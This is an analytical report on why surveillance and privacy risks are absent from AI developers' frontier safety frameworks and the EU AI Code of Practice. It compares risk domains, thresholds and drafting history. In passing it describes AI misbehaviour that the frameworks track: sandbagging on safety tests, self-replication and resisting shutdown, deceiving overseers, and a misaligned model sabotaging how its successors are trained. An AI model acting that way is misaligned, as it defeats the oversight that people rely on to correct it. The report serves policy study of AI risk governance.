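# Why surveillance and privacy risks are largely absent from frontier safety frameworks

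## Frontier safety frameworks and the surveillance risk in question

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it will look for in its most capable models and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

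Most of the twelve frameworks cover the same few dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None lists surveillance as a separate threat, though a model that can read, search and reason can help someone find out who a person is, where they live or what they think. Developers mostly put their rules about this in usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model and work quite differently from safety frameworks.

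### How a framework works

Developers use different terms for broadly the same procedure. Biological weapons are the clearest example because companies have described their thresholds for these weapons in the most detail.

A developer starts by choosing its risk domains, the classes of harm that the framework will cover. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this sort of planning as the stage that determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the organisation consults and how it will measure success. A risk can drop out altogether at this stage, because every later step happens within a chosen domain. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to safety standards whose first aim is to protect "human life and physical integrity". Someone who starts from standards like these will probably think of pandemics well before surveillance.

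For each domain, the developer writes a threat model that describes who could use a model to cause harm, what steps they would take, and how severe the harm would be. In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory work. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to help someone follow one of them.

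Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. They often define it in terms of uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with the model than with other available tools. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

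The risk attributed to a new model depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the tools of 2021, everything the model can do that older software couldn't counts towards its risk. Some companies instead assess marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. (The report reviews the evidence on advanced AI for policymakers and was written with guidance from over 100 experts.) When a company assesses only marginal risk, a dangerous model can pass because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

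A threshold also has to be something people can check. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended defining thresholds by observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young to do this reliably for every risk. The standard is easier to meet for a laboratory protocol, which can be tested to see if it works, than for surveillance, where the harm depends on who is using the model and whom they are asking about.

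Developers then test the model. They run question sets, hire experts to attack the model and find out what it will do, and sometimes run uplift trials, which measure how much novices gain from having the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic combined an uplift trial with a public biology benchmark and tests of whether the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because they learn little from a refusal about what would happen if someone got around it.

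If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to respond, for example by better protecting the model's parameters from theft, filtering and monitoring outputs, or restricting access, and then check how much risk remains. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Bengio and colleagues call such promises if-then commitments. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and added safeguards before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues also caution that outside checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks are still scarce. Including a risk in a framework therefore doesn't guarantee protection against it, but it does require the company to check for it.

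### How a usage policy differs

A usage policy is a simpler set of rules on what customers may do with a model, which the developer enforces by monitoring, blocking requests and banning accounts. British officials already listed the two separately in 2023. The first of their nine safety processes was "responsible capability scaling", their name for the procedure above, and the eighth was preventing and monitoring misuse.

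Frameworks and usage policies overlap somewhat, because a developer whose model crosses a framework's threshold will often respond with monitoring and customer checks as well. They differ in what triggers action. A framework requires the developer to find out before release what the model could do for a bad actor. Under a usage policy, the customer is responsible for following the rules, and the developer steps in when it notices a breach, without having to measure anything in advance.

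Usage policies on surveillance are hard to enforce because developers may not recognize surveillance requests. A customer who pastes in a list of names may be a journalist, a debt collector or a secret police officer, and all three may send the same request. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees no requests at all. A surveillance rule that exists only in a usage policy therefore depends largely on users choosing to follow it.

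### What counts as surveillance

The risk is that a model helps a user surveil people who are not its users, by linking their accounts or by identifying, locating, profiling or ranking them. These people have not agreed to any terms of service and will usually never learn that anyone asked about them.

Linking accounts might mean matching a pseudonymous forum poster to a professional profile through writing style and stray personal details. If the match reveals a real name, it is deanonymization. Geolocation means working out where someone is or lives, for instance from the background of a holiday photo. Profiling means guessing things like a person's health, politics or income, and ranking puts people in order, such as employees by how likely they are to join a union. A jealous former partner might do any of this to one person, but it becomes mass surveillance when, for example, an interior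 ministry does it to a whole city without suspecting anyone in particular.

A model can also repeat names, phone numbers or addresses from its training data. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) treats this as privacy leakage. A developer can reduce such leakage by cleaning the data, but the surveillance risk is separate, because a model that has memorised nothing about anyone can still help a user work out who wrote a post that they paste in.

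### Why labour has been the limit

Many people's privacy depends only partly on secrecy. Their employer, friends, photographs and opinions are in public view, but they are scattered over a dozen sites and several years, and nobody has the time to collect it all and work out what it reveals as a whole.

States have also been limited by the labour needed to analyse the data they already hold. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021), an early survey of the risks of text-generating AI, noted that sifting mass surveillance datasets had once taken millions of human analysts, and that AI was increasingly automating the work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise emphasises that state surveillance is older than AI, but that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of sustaining it at scale. The paper adds that the practice is not confined to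 authoritarian states, citing the international market in surveillance technology as evidence.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a trained investigator needs four hours to identify the person behind one anonymous account. Identifying 10,000 people this way would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for twenty investigators. Few employers or local police forces would pay for that, and those that did would have to choose their targets with some care. If a model can do each account for two dollars, the whole job costs $20,000. Investigators could already do the same work, but the lower cost leaves little reason to choose targets carefully.

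This fits awkwardly with the way some developers define a threshold. Meta's framework, in the version that METR quotes, bases its threshold on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Surveillance would nearly always fail that test, because a government with enough staff could do it already. OpenAI's High thresholds are broader and cover capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. A large enough fall in the price of surveillance could qualify, if one accepts that the harm is severe. Anthropic's threshold for helping state weapons programmes, in a since-replaced version of its policy, counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as uplift. The concept of uplift can therefore include making labour cheaper, and developers have already applied it that broadly to weapons.

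Cheaper analysis does not provide access to bank records, phone locations or private messages, which still have to be bought, stolen or obtained through legal powers. The labour argument is therefore strongest for information that is already public, and for governments and companies that already hold large files on people. It is weaker for a lone stalker whose target has left few traces.

### Who has already listed the risk

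Surveillance had been identified as a risk of language models two years before the first framework, so its absence from the frameworks can't be explained by nobody having thought of it. The 2021 survey gave "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" its own entry, and Weidinger and colleagues, who wrote it, published a taxonomy of language-model risks in 2022. Their example was a user who gives a model a batch of text and asks it to flag anything critical of the government. They expected this to make finding dissenters cheaper, and to lead people who anticipate being watched to censor themselves. At the time, they classed this as an "anticipated" risk whose likelihood needed further analysis. They based the forecast on reasoning and did not measure what a language model could do for a censor.

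The fullest tally of such lists comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT that collects risks from other people's classifications and sorts them into 24 subdomains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, drew 1,612 risks from 65 documents in the edition that runs to March 2025. Surveillance-related subjects turn up about as often as the ones that dominate the frameworks:

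| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy by leaking or inferring sensitive information | 5% | 59% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% |

Neither of the first two rows isolates surveillance. The privacy row combines inference about strangers with leaks of training data, and the second row groups malicious surveillance with propaganda. The stalker would fall under the first and the interior ministry under the second. The figures also record how often people mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how severe it is. A developer could fairly reply that its framework was never meant to mirror the literature. Still, the table makes it hard to call surveillance a fringe concern. The database has since grown to over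 1,700 risks from 74 classifications, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and both subdomains remain in it.

Lawmakers and other rule-writers show a similar interest, at least in privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate the documents in AGORA, a dataset of AI governance texts, against the same 24 subdomains. Compromise of privacy was among the five subdomains covered by the most documents, while centralisation of power was among the five covered by the fewest. Mass surveillance falls partly under both, so the number of documents about privacy probably overstates how much attention mass surveillance gets as an instrument of power.

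Bengio and colleagues offer the most direct outside comment on the frameworks. They observe that existing frameworks concentrate on a subset of risk domains, so some prominent risks receive "less emphasis", and they give unlawful surveillance as one of two examples. They do not explain why the frameworks concentrate on those domains. One of the two works they cite on surveillance is a 2019 Carnegie Endowment study that predates the general-purpose chatbots the frameworks govern, so it establishes that AI surveillance is a serious problem but does not show how much a chatbot adds to it.

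Their own report has meanwhile moved in the same direction as the companies. The 2025 edition covered privacy, but the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its chapter on risks has no section on surveillance. For broader concerns, which it says include human rights and privacy, it refers readers to other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations panel. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, which includes a domain for human rights, information and democracy. The panel names large-scale surveillance as a threat to privacy, according to *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, a summary by the press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda.

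People who work on frontier safety seem to cover weapons and loss of control, while people who work on human rights cover surveillance. The companies' frameworks came out of frontier safety work. This only partly explains the omission, because it leaves open why surveillance was left to human rights work when the same models are involved. Four explanations have been offered: the harm falls on individuals and stays below the scale the frameworks are meant for, surveillance ability is hard to measure, the same abilities serve legitimate work, and the subject is politically sensitive when governments are customers. Some of these do not appear in developers' own documents, and a reason that outsiders attribute to a company needs different evidence from one the company has given itself.

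## What developers' frameworks track

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the companies give no reason for leaving out surveillance and do not mention having considered it. One would expect an explanation from a developer that had weighed surveillance and decided against tracking it. Each document runs to about twenty pages, which leaves room for one, and OpenAI uses part of that space to explain why it demoted or dropped other risks.

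The table below lists the risk domains in all twelve published frameworks. The entries for the nine companies after Google DeepMind are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and some of those companies may have revised their frameworks since. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Framework and edition | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
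| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
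| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, as of December 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, as of December 2025 | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |
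| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, as of December 2025 | Cyber offence; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |

Biological or chemical weapons appear in every framework except Cohere's. Nine of the twelve list cyberattacks, and six list automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, and only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination. No company lists surveillance, loss of privacy or the identification of strangers. METR's comparison summarizes each framework in a line or two, so a passing remark about surveillance wouldn't appear in it, but a whole risk domain should.

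The twelve companies probably didn't reach independent judgements about surveillance, because they borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its five criteria for choosing what to track, and notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed its own framework. If the earliest companies left out surveillance simply because nobody in their circle was working on it, later ones could have copied the omission. The documents don't show whether this happened, but the possibility makes the absence of surveillance from all twelve frameworks weaker evidence of a considered decision.

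### Where the words appear

The word "surveillance" does not appear in the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind frameworks. It is also absent from OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it complies with EU and Californian law.

"Privacy" does turn up, though only in passing:

- Anthropic gives it as one of four example reasons for blacking out parts of a published risk report, alongside legal obligations, trade secrets and public safety. The aim is to protect "the personal privacy of individuals", presumably people whom the report would otherwise expose.
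- OpenAI mentions "data privacy controls" in an appendix on protecting its own systems from intruders.
- OpenAI's compliance document has the word in the name of a programme, the "Information Security and Privacy Program", which guards model weights, training data and customer data.
- Google DeepMind's framework does not contain the word.

In each case the company is protecting information it holds. None of these passages covers the person whom a user asks a model to identify or locate.

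A word search can miss risks that a company describes in other terms. "Monitoring" appears throughout all four documents, but it refers to watching models, customers and staff for signs of danger. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes identity checks on users, more human investigators and better channels to law enforcement. Google DeepMind mentions user verification and account moderation. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders", meaning both people and AI systems.

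These are reasonable security measures, and a company watching its own staff is very different from a government watching a city. Still, Anthropic evidently expects AI to be good at finding suspicious people by searching many records. It relies on that ability as a safeguard and does not list it as a risk.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic sets two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The higher one concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world to develop such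 a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, with enough autonomy and skill at deception to make sabotage plausible. The concern is that such a system could, deliberately or by accident, permanently raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or tested.

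Automated research is the broadest of the four. It covers models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess. Anthropic would treat the threshold as met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also treat it as met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or was expected to, and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason.

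This list omits both surveillance and cyberattacks. An older version of the policy, which METR summarised in 2025, covered cyber operations as well as radiological and nuclear weapons, so the list has become narrower in some respects. Few people would infer from the list that Anthropic considers cyberattacks harmless, and the omission of surveillance is equally poor evidence that the company considers it harmless or singled it out for exclusion.

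Anthropic says that the policy is not comprehensive. It focuses on the catastrophic risks that the company gives highest priority, while the usage policy and research on societal impacts "address other concerns". This is a general reason for keeping the list short. Anthropic does not name the other concerns, so the reason applies to surveillance only if one assumes that surveillance is among them.

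Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, revising what it tracks several times. It added a threshold for AI research, added and later replaced one for state weapons programmes, and downgraded autonomous replication from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a prompt for further evaluation. The changelog never mentions surveillance, and neglect of the document is unlikely to be the reason.

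Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the threats above and explain how the company decided which catastrophic risks to assess. If Anthropic decided that surveillance was a catastrophic risk, it could add it to a report at any time without writing a tenth version of its framework.

For now, the omission affects how contracts are reviewed. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the scaling policy. The officer would have little basis for objecting to a contract to analyse a population's messages, because the policy contains no threshold that such a contract would obviously trigger. Any objection would have to come from whoever checks the contract against the usage policy.

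### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI keeps two lists of capabilities. It measures those on one list, the Tracked Categories, whenever it deploys a model that the framework covers, and it sets two thresholds for each category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
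|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
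| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity could serve as a template for a surveillance threshold. It applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The hours an investigator needs to unmask one anonymous account are a similar bottleneck. OpenAI could define a High threshold for surveillance as, say, the ability to identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts in bulk without human help. Wording the threshold would be easier than getting OpenAI to regard the harm as severe.

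OpenAI's second list consists of Research Categories, which do not qualify for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI undertakes to work out threat models and better tests for them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in a safety test than in real use
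- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2025, OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons to a Research Category, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The framework therefore still includes a risk that the company can barely test, and commits it to further work on that risk. Surveillance would be much easier to study, since anyone can set up a few fictional people online and ask a model to find them. Difficulty of measurement might explain why OpenAI doesn't track surveillance, but not why it hasn't made surveillance a Research Category. That would need another explanation, such as the one OpenAI gave for removing persuasion from the framework, that the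 harm did not fit its definition of severe.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates what tracking a risk category can lead to. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It cited this evidence and a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons to slow down. It paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It also moved work on Astra into more isolated computing environments and began monitoring the model whenever it was used with tools. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

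If OpenAI had instead found that Astra could identify who wrote thousands of anonymous posts, it might well have added safeguards, and its usage policy might have given it reason to. But the framework would not have required OpenAI to look for that ability, or to hold back the model after finding it. OpenAI also said in August that it would develop the framework further, to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it did not announce any new risk domains.

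### The nearest misses

One phrase in Anthropic's threshold for automated research could cover mass surveillance, but only at a stretch. The threshold concerns research fields in which rapid progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". That phrase normally refers to the balance between states, whereas a government that can watch all of its citizens gains power over its own population. The threshold also depends on how fast a model can advance a field of research. A ministry that uses an ordinary commercial model to read intercepted messages is not advancing any field, so this use would not come near the threshold however many people the ministry watched.

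The misalignment threshold is arguably a better precedent, though its subject is less closely related to surveillance. Anthropic heads the relevant column "capability or usage threshold", and for misaligned AI it considers how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, as well as how capable it is. It adds that the threshold may one day apply to AI deployed within government. There, the threshold would cover an AI sabotaging the government, but not a government using an obedient AI against its citizens. The same approach would still suit surveillance well. A developer could set a threshold for a model with standing access to a national police database, even if the model were no more capable than the one on an ordinary phone.

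Of the domains in developers' frameworks, Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation domain covers the kind of harm most similar to surveillance. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe additional harm. Google DeepMind calls the domain exploratory and says that research on it is at an early stage. It also argues against costly security measures because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Since Google DeepMind included manipulation despite the early research and slow harm, anyone who cites these as reasons for omitting surveillance needs to explain how surveillance differs.

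Surveillance differs in at least one relevant way. Google DeepMind's definition concerns changes that occur over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so a tester can recruit volunteers, let them talk to the model and see whether their beliefs have changed. A surveillance target never talks to the model. The tester instead needs real people who have left traces, which raises its own privacy problems, or invented people with convincing traces. This makes testing more awkward but still possible.

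Google DeepMind also has a tier that might cover surveillance without classing it as catastrophic. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They apply so far to CBRN weapons and to machine-learning research and misalignment. The company says it may add further risks as its threat modelling develops, and that it continues to look for new risk domains. Someone who accepts that surveillance is harmful, but doubts that it belongs in the same category as pandemics, would find it hard to object to including it at this lower level.

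Cyberattack domains already cover one route to surveillance. A government that cannot legally demand private messages may try to hack the phones they are stored on, and a model that could automate this against well-protected devices might well cross OpenAI's High threshold. The resulting safeguards would make some kinds of spying harder as a side effect. They would do nothing about a government that already has the messages, or an employer reading its workers' public posts, because neither needs to hack anything.

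NVIDIA and Cohere have the best claim to be exceptions. METR notes that both companies emphasise risks specific to particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere lists child sexual exploitation, which harms children one at a time, so a framework need not be limited to mass casualties. Both list unlawful discrimination, which is close to the kind of profiling in which a model ranks job applicants or tenants. But surveillance can do harm without discrimination. An employer that builds a detailed secret file on every worker and treats them all equally badly has not discriminated against anyone, and a stalker can find a former partner's new address without ranking people.

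These two broader frameworks also have fewer of the elements that make it useful for a framework to cover a risk. METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine common elements. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine, while NVIDIA had five and Cohere had four. NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver were the only companies without capability thresholds. METR also found no commitment from NVIDIA or Cohere to test for a model's full capabilities or to run tests at set times. NVIDIA set conditions for halting development, but Cohere set none for halting development or release. If Cohere added surveillance to its list of harms, its framework would still not state the level of capability at which the company had to act.

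## What the EU code and US state laws require developers to assess

Companies can leave surveillance out of a voluntary framework without justifying it. They have less freedom in the European Union, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which can include harm to fundamental rights. But developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which lists only four risks that they must all assess, and surveillance isn't one of them. US state laws are narrower still. California's, for example, mainly covers deaths, injuries and property damage.

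### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

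The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. Serious harm to fundamental rights can be enough to meet it, and privacy and data protection are both fundamental rights under EU law.

Surveillance is more likely to fail the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would exclude surveillance, as Meta's "uniquely enable" test does, because enough staff could do the work without the model. But it would also exclude most cyberattacks, which are one of the code's four mandatory risks, since criminals were breaking into computers long before language models existed. It makes more sense to ask whether the most advanced models make a risk substantially worse, and for surveillance the answer depends more on experiments than on legal interpretation.

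### What signatories must assess, and what they may add

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in its final version in July 2025, turned the definition into a procedure. The EU's AI Office chose independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, to lead the drafting. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

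Some of the code's drafters come from the frontier safety field, which also produced the companies' own frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one working group, also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair, led the paper on open problems in frontier risk management. Marietje Schaake, another chair, came from outside that field and is a former member of the European Parliament.

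Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Manipulation comes closest to surveillance, because the code's description of it includes "personalised targeting", and a model needs to know something about a person to tailor a message to them. But tests for manipulation, as in Google DeepMind's manipulation domain, would measure how well the model persuades people, not what it can find out about them.

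Signatories must also consider risks other than these four. Appendix 1.1 of the code lists five broad types of risk, including "Risks to fundamental rights", and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile a list of possible systemic risks. One example is "privacy and the protection of personal data". Another is "concentration of power", which could describe a government that watches its whole population. The appendix doesn't use the word "surveillance", but a provider could easily include it under either example.

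Suppose a provider finds that its new model can cheaply link pseudonymous accounts to real people. Under Measure 2.1 of the code, it would:

1. list the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, taking into account past incidents, evidence about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office or its scientific panel
2. analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list
3. decide which of them are systemic

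In the second step, the provider checks for three essential characteristics, which repeat the legal definition, and six contributing ones. Surveillance would have some of the six, because a small number of people can use it to cause great harm, and someone whose name has become public can't easily become anonymous again. The code's list of possible sources of risk also includes "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and the ability to process large volumes of data.

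A provider that decides surveillance is a systemic risk has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators who know the subject. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The provider has to do none of this if it decides that surveillance is not systemic. The decision is therefore made by the company that would have to do the work, and this probably matters more than the exact wording of the appendix.

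The EU code gives developers some reason not to drop a risk just because it is hard to measure, since it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully. Signatories must record their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The public sees a summary at most, so a company could have considered surveillance, decided to leave it out and given regulators its reasons without anyone else knowing.

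Signatories also have to report serious incidents. These include cases in which a model leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which signatories must report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. A developer might therefore have to report a surveillance incident even though it had no duty to test for surveillance beforehand. It would then have to consider the incident when it next compiled its list of risks.

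### How the list changed between drafts

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first three drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The treatment of rights changed in each version:

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Privacy and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify further risks, for example "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance" |
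| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to considering "privacy infringements and surveillance" |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Privacy is on a list "for potential consideration"; surveillance is gone |
| Final code | The same four | Signatories must draw on privacy as an example when listing possible risks; surveillance is still absent |

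No version of the EU code required developers to assess privacy or surveillance risks. In the third draft, the chairs moved one rights-related risk, discrimination, from the mandatory list to the optional one.

The final code is somewhat stronger on rights than the third draft. Under the third draft, signatories had to add a risk only if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it, and they were to consider the optional list "as appropriate". The final version requires every signatory to draw on the examples. It also adds concentration of power and the entry about capabilities that infringe fundamental rights, but it doesn't restore the word "surveillance", which was in the first two drafts.

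According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs chose the mandatory risks partly by considering whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether model providers could meaningfully assess it, and whether earlier work had shown how to assess at least some aspects of it. This is good evidence that a risk can be left off an official list because it is hard to measure, but weaker evidence about surveillance, because the draft doesn't explain how surveillance fared on these criteria. The chairs dropped the practical criteria from the third draft because, they said, these might change and could depend on a signatory's circumstances. Manipulation remained mandatory throughout, although methods for measuring it are still immature.

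### The dispute over the third draft

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had shortened the list because some of the serious risks they had considered were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms; and the Digital Markets Act.

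This is a more specific reason than developers have given in their own frameworks, and it fits privacy fairly well because the GDPR already restricts what organisations may do with personal data, whatever software they use. But hacking and making nerve agents are also illegal, and the chairs kept both on the mandatory list. So the argument also depends on data protection law working better against surveillance than criminal law does against hacking. That might be true for a European employer, whom a regulator can inspect and fine, but it is much less likely for an anonymous stalker or a foreign intelligence agency.

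The digital rights group CDT rejected the chairs' reasoning. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that existing digital laws do not deal with the rights risks of general-purpose models unless the code contains specific protections. CDT also pointed to Recital 110, a passage in the Act's preamble that includes harm to privacy among its examples of systemic risk.

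Later that March, a group that included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European branch wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president. In *Civil society's urgent warning*, they complained that the third draft had turned the investigation of risks into "an optional risk selection process by model providers". They expected this to weaken other parts of the code too. For instance, outside evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider had selected, and companies building on a model would receive less information about the other risks.

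The signatories replied to three arguments for the shorter list, one of which was convenience. They quoted an explainer in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories objected that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the code copies what companies already assess, and companies then assess what is in the code, an early omission can become an official standard without anyone deciding that it should.

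Another argument was that rights risks arise mostly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should assess them. The signatories answered that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have. I think the product-level argument is partly right for surveillance, because a model is more dangerous when it is connected to a police database. But when someone pastes a stranger's posts into ChatGPT, OpenAI has developed both the model and the product, so there is no downstream company to assess the risk.

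The remaining argument was that systemic risks must come from high-impact capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading, since the Act also covers models with equivalent impact. This is their weakest reply, because the equivalent-impact provision determines which models the Act covers, while the definition of systemic risk still requires a link to high-impact capabilities. They could have argued instead that many rights risks, including surveillance, get worse as models become more capable.

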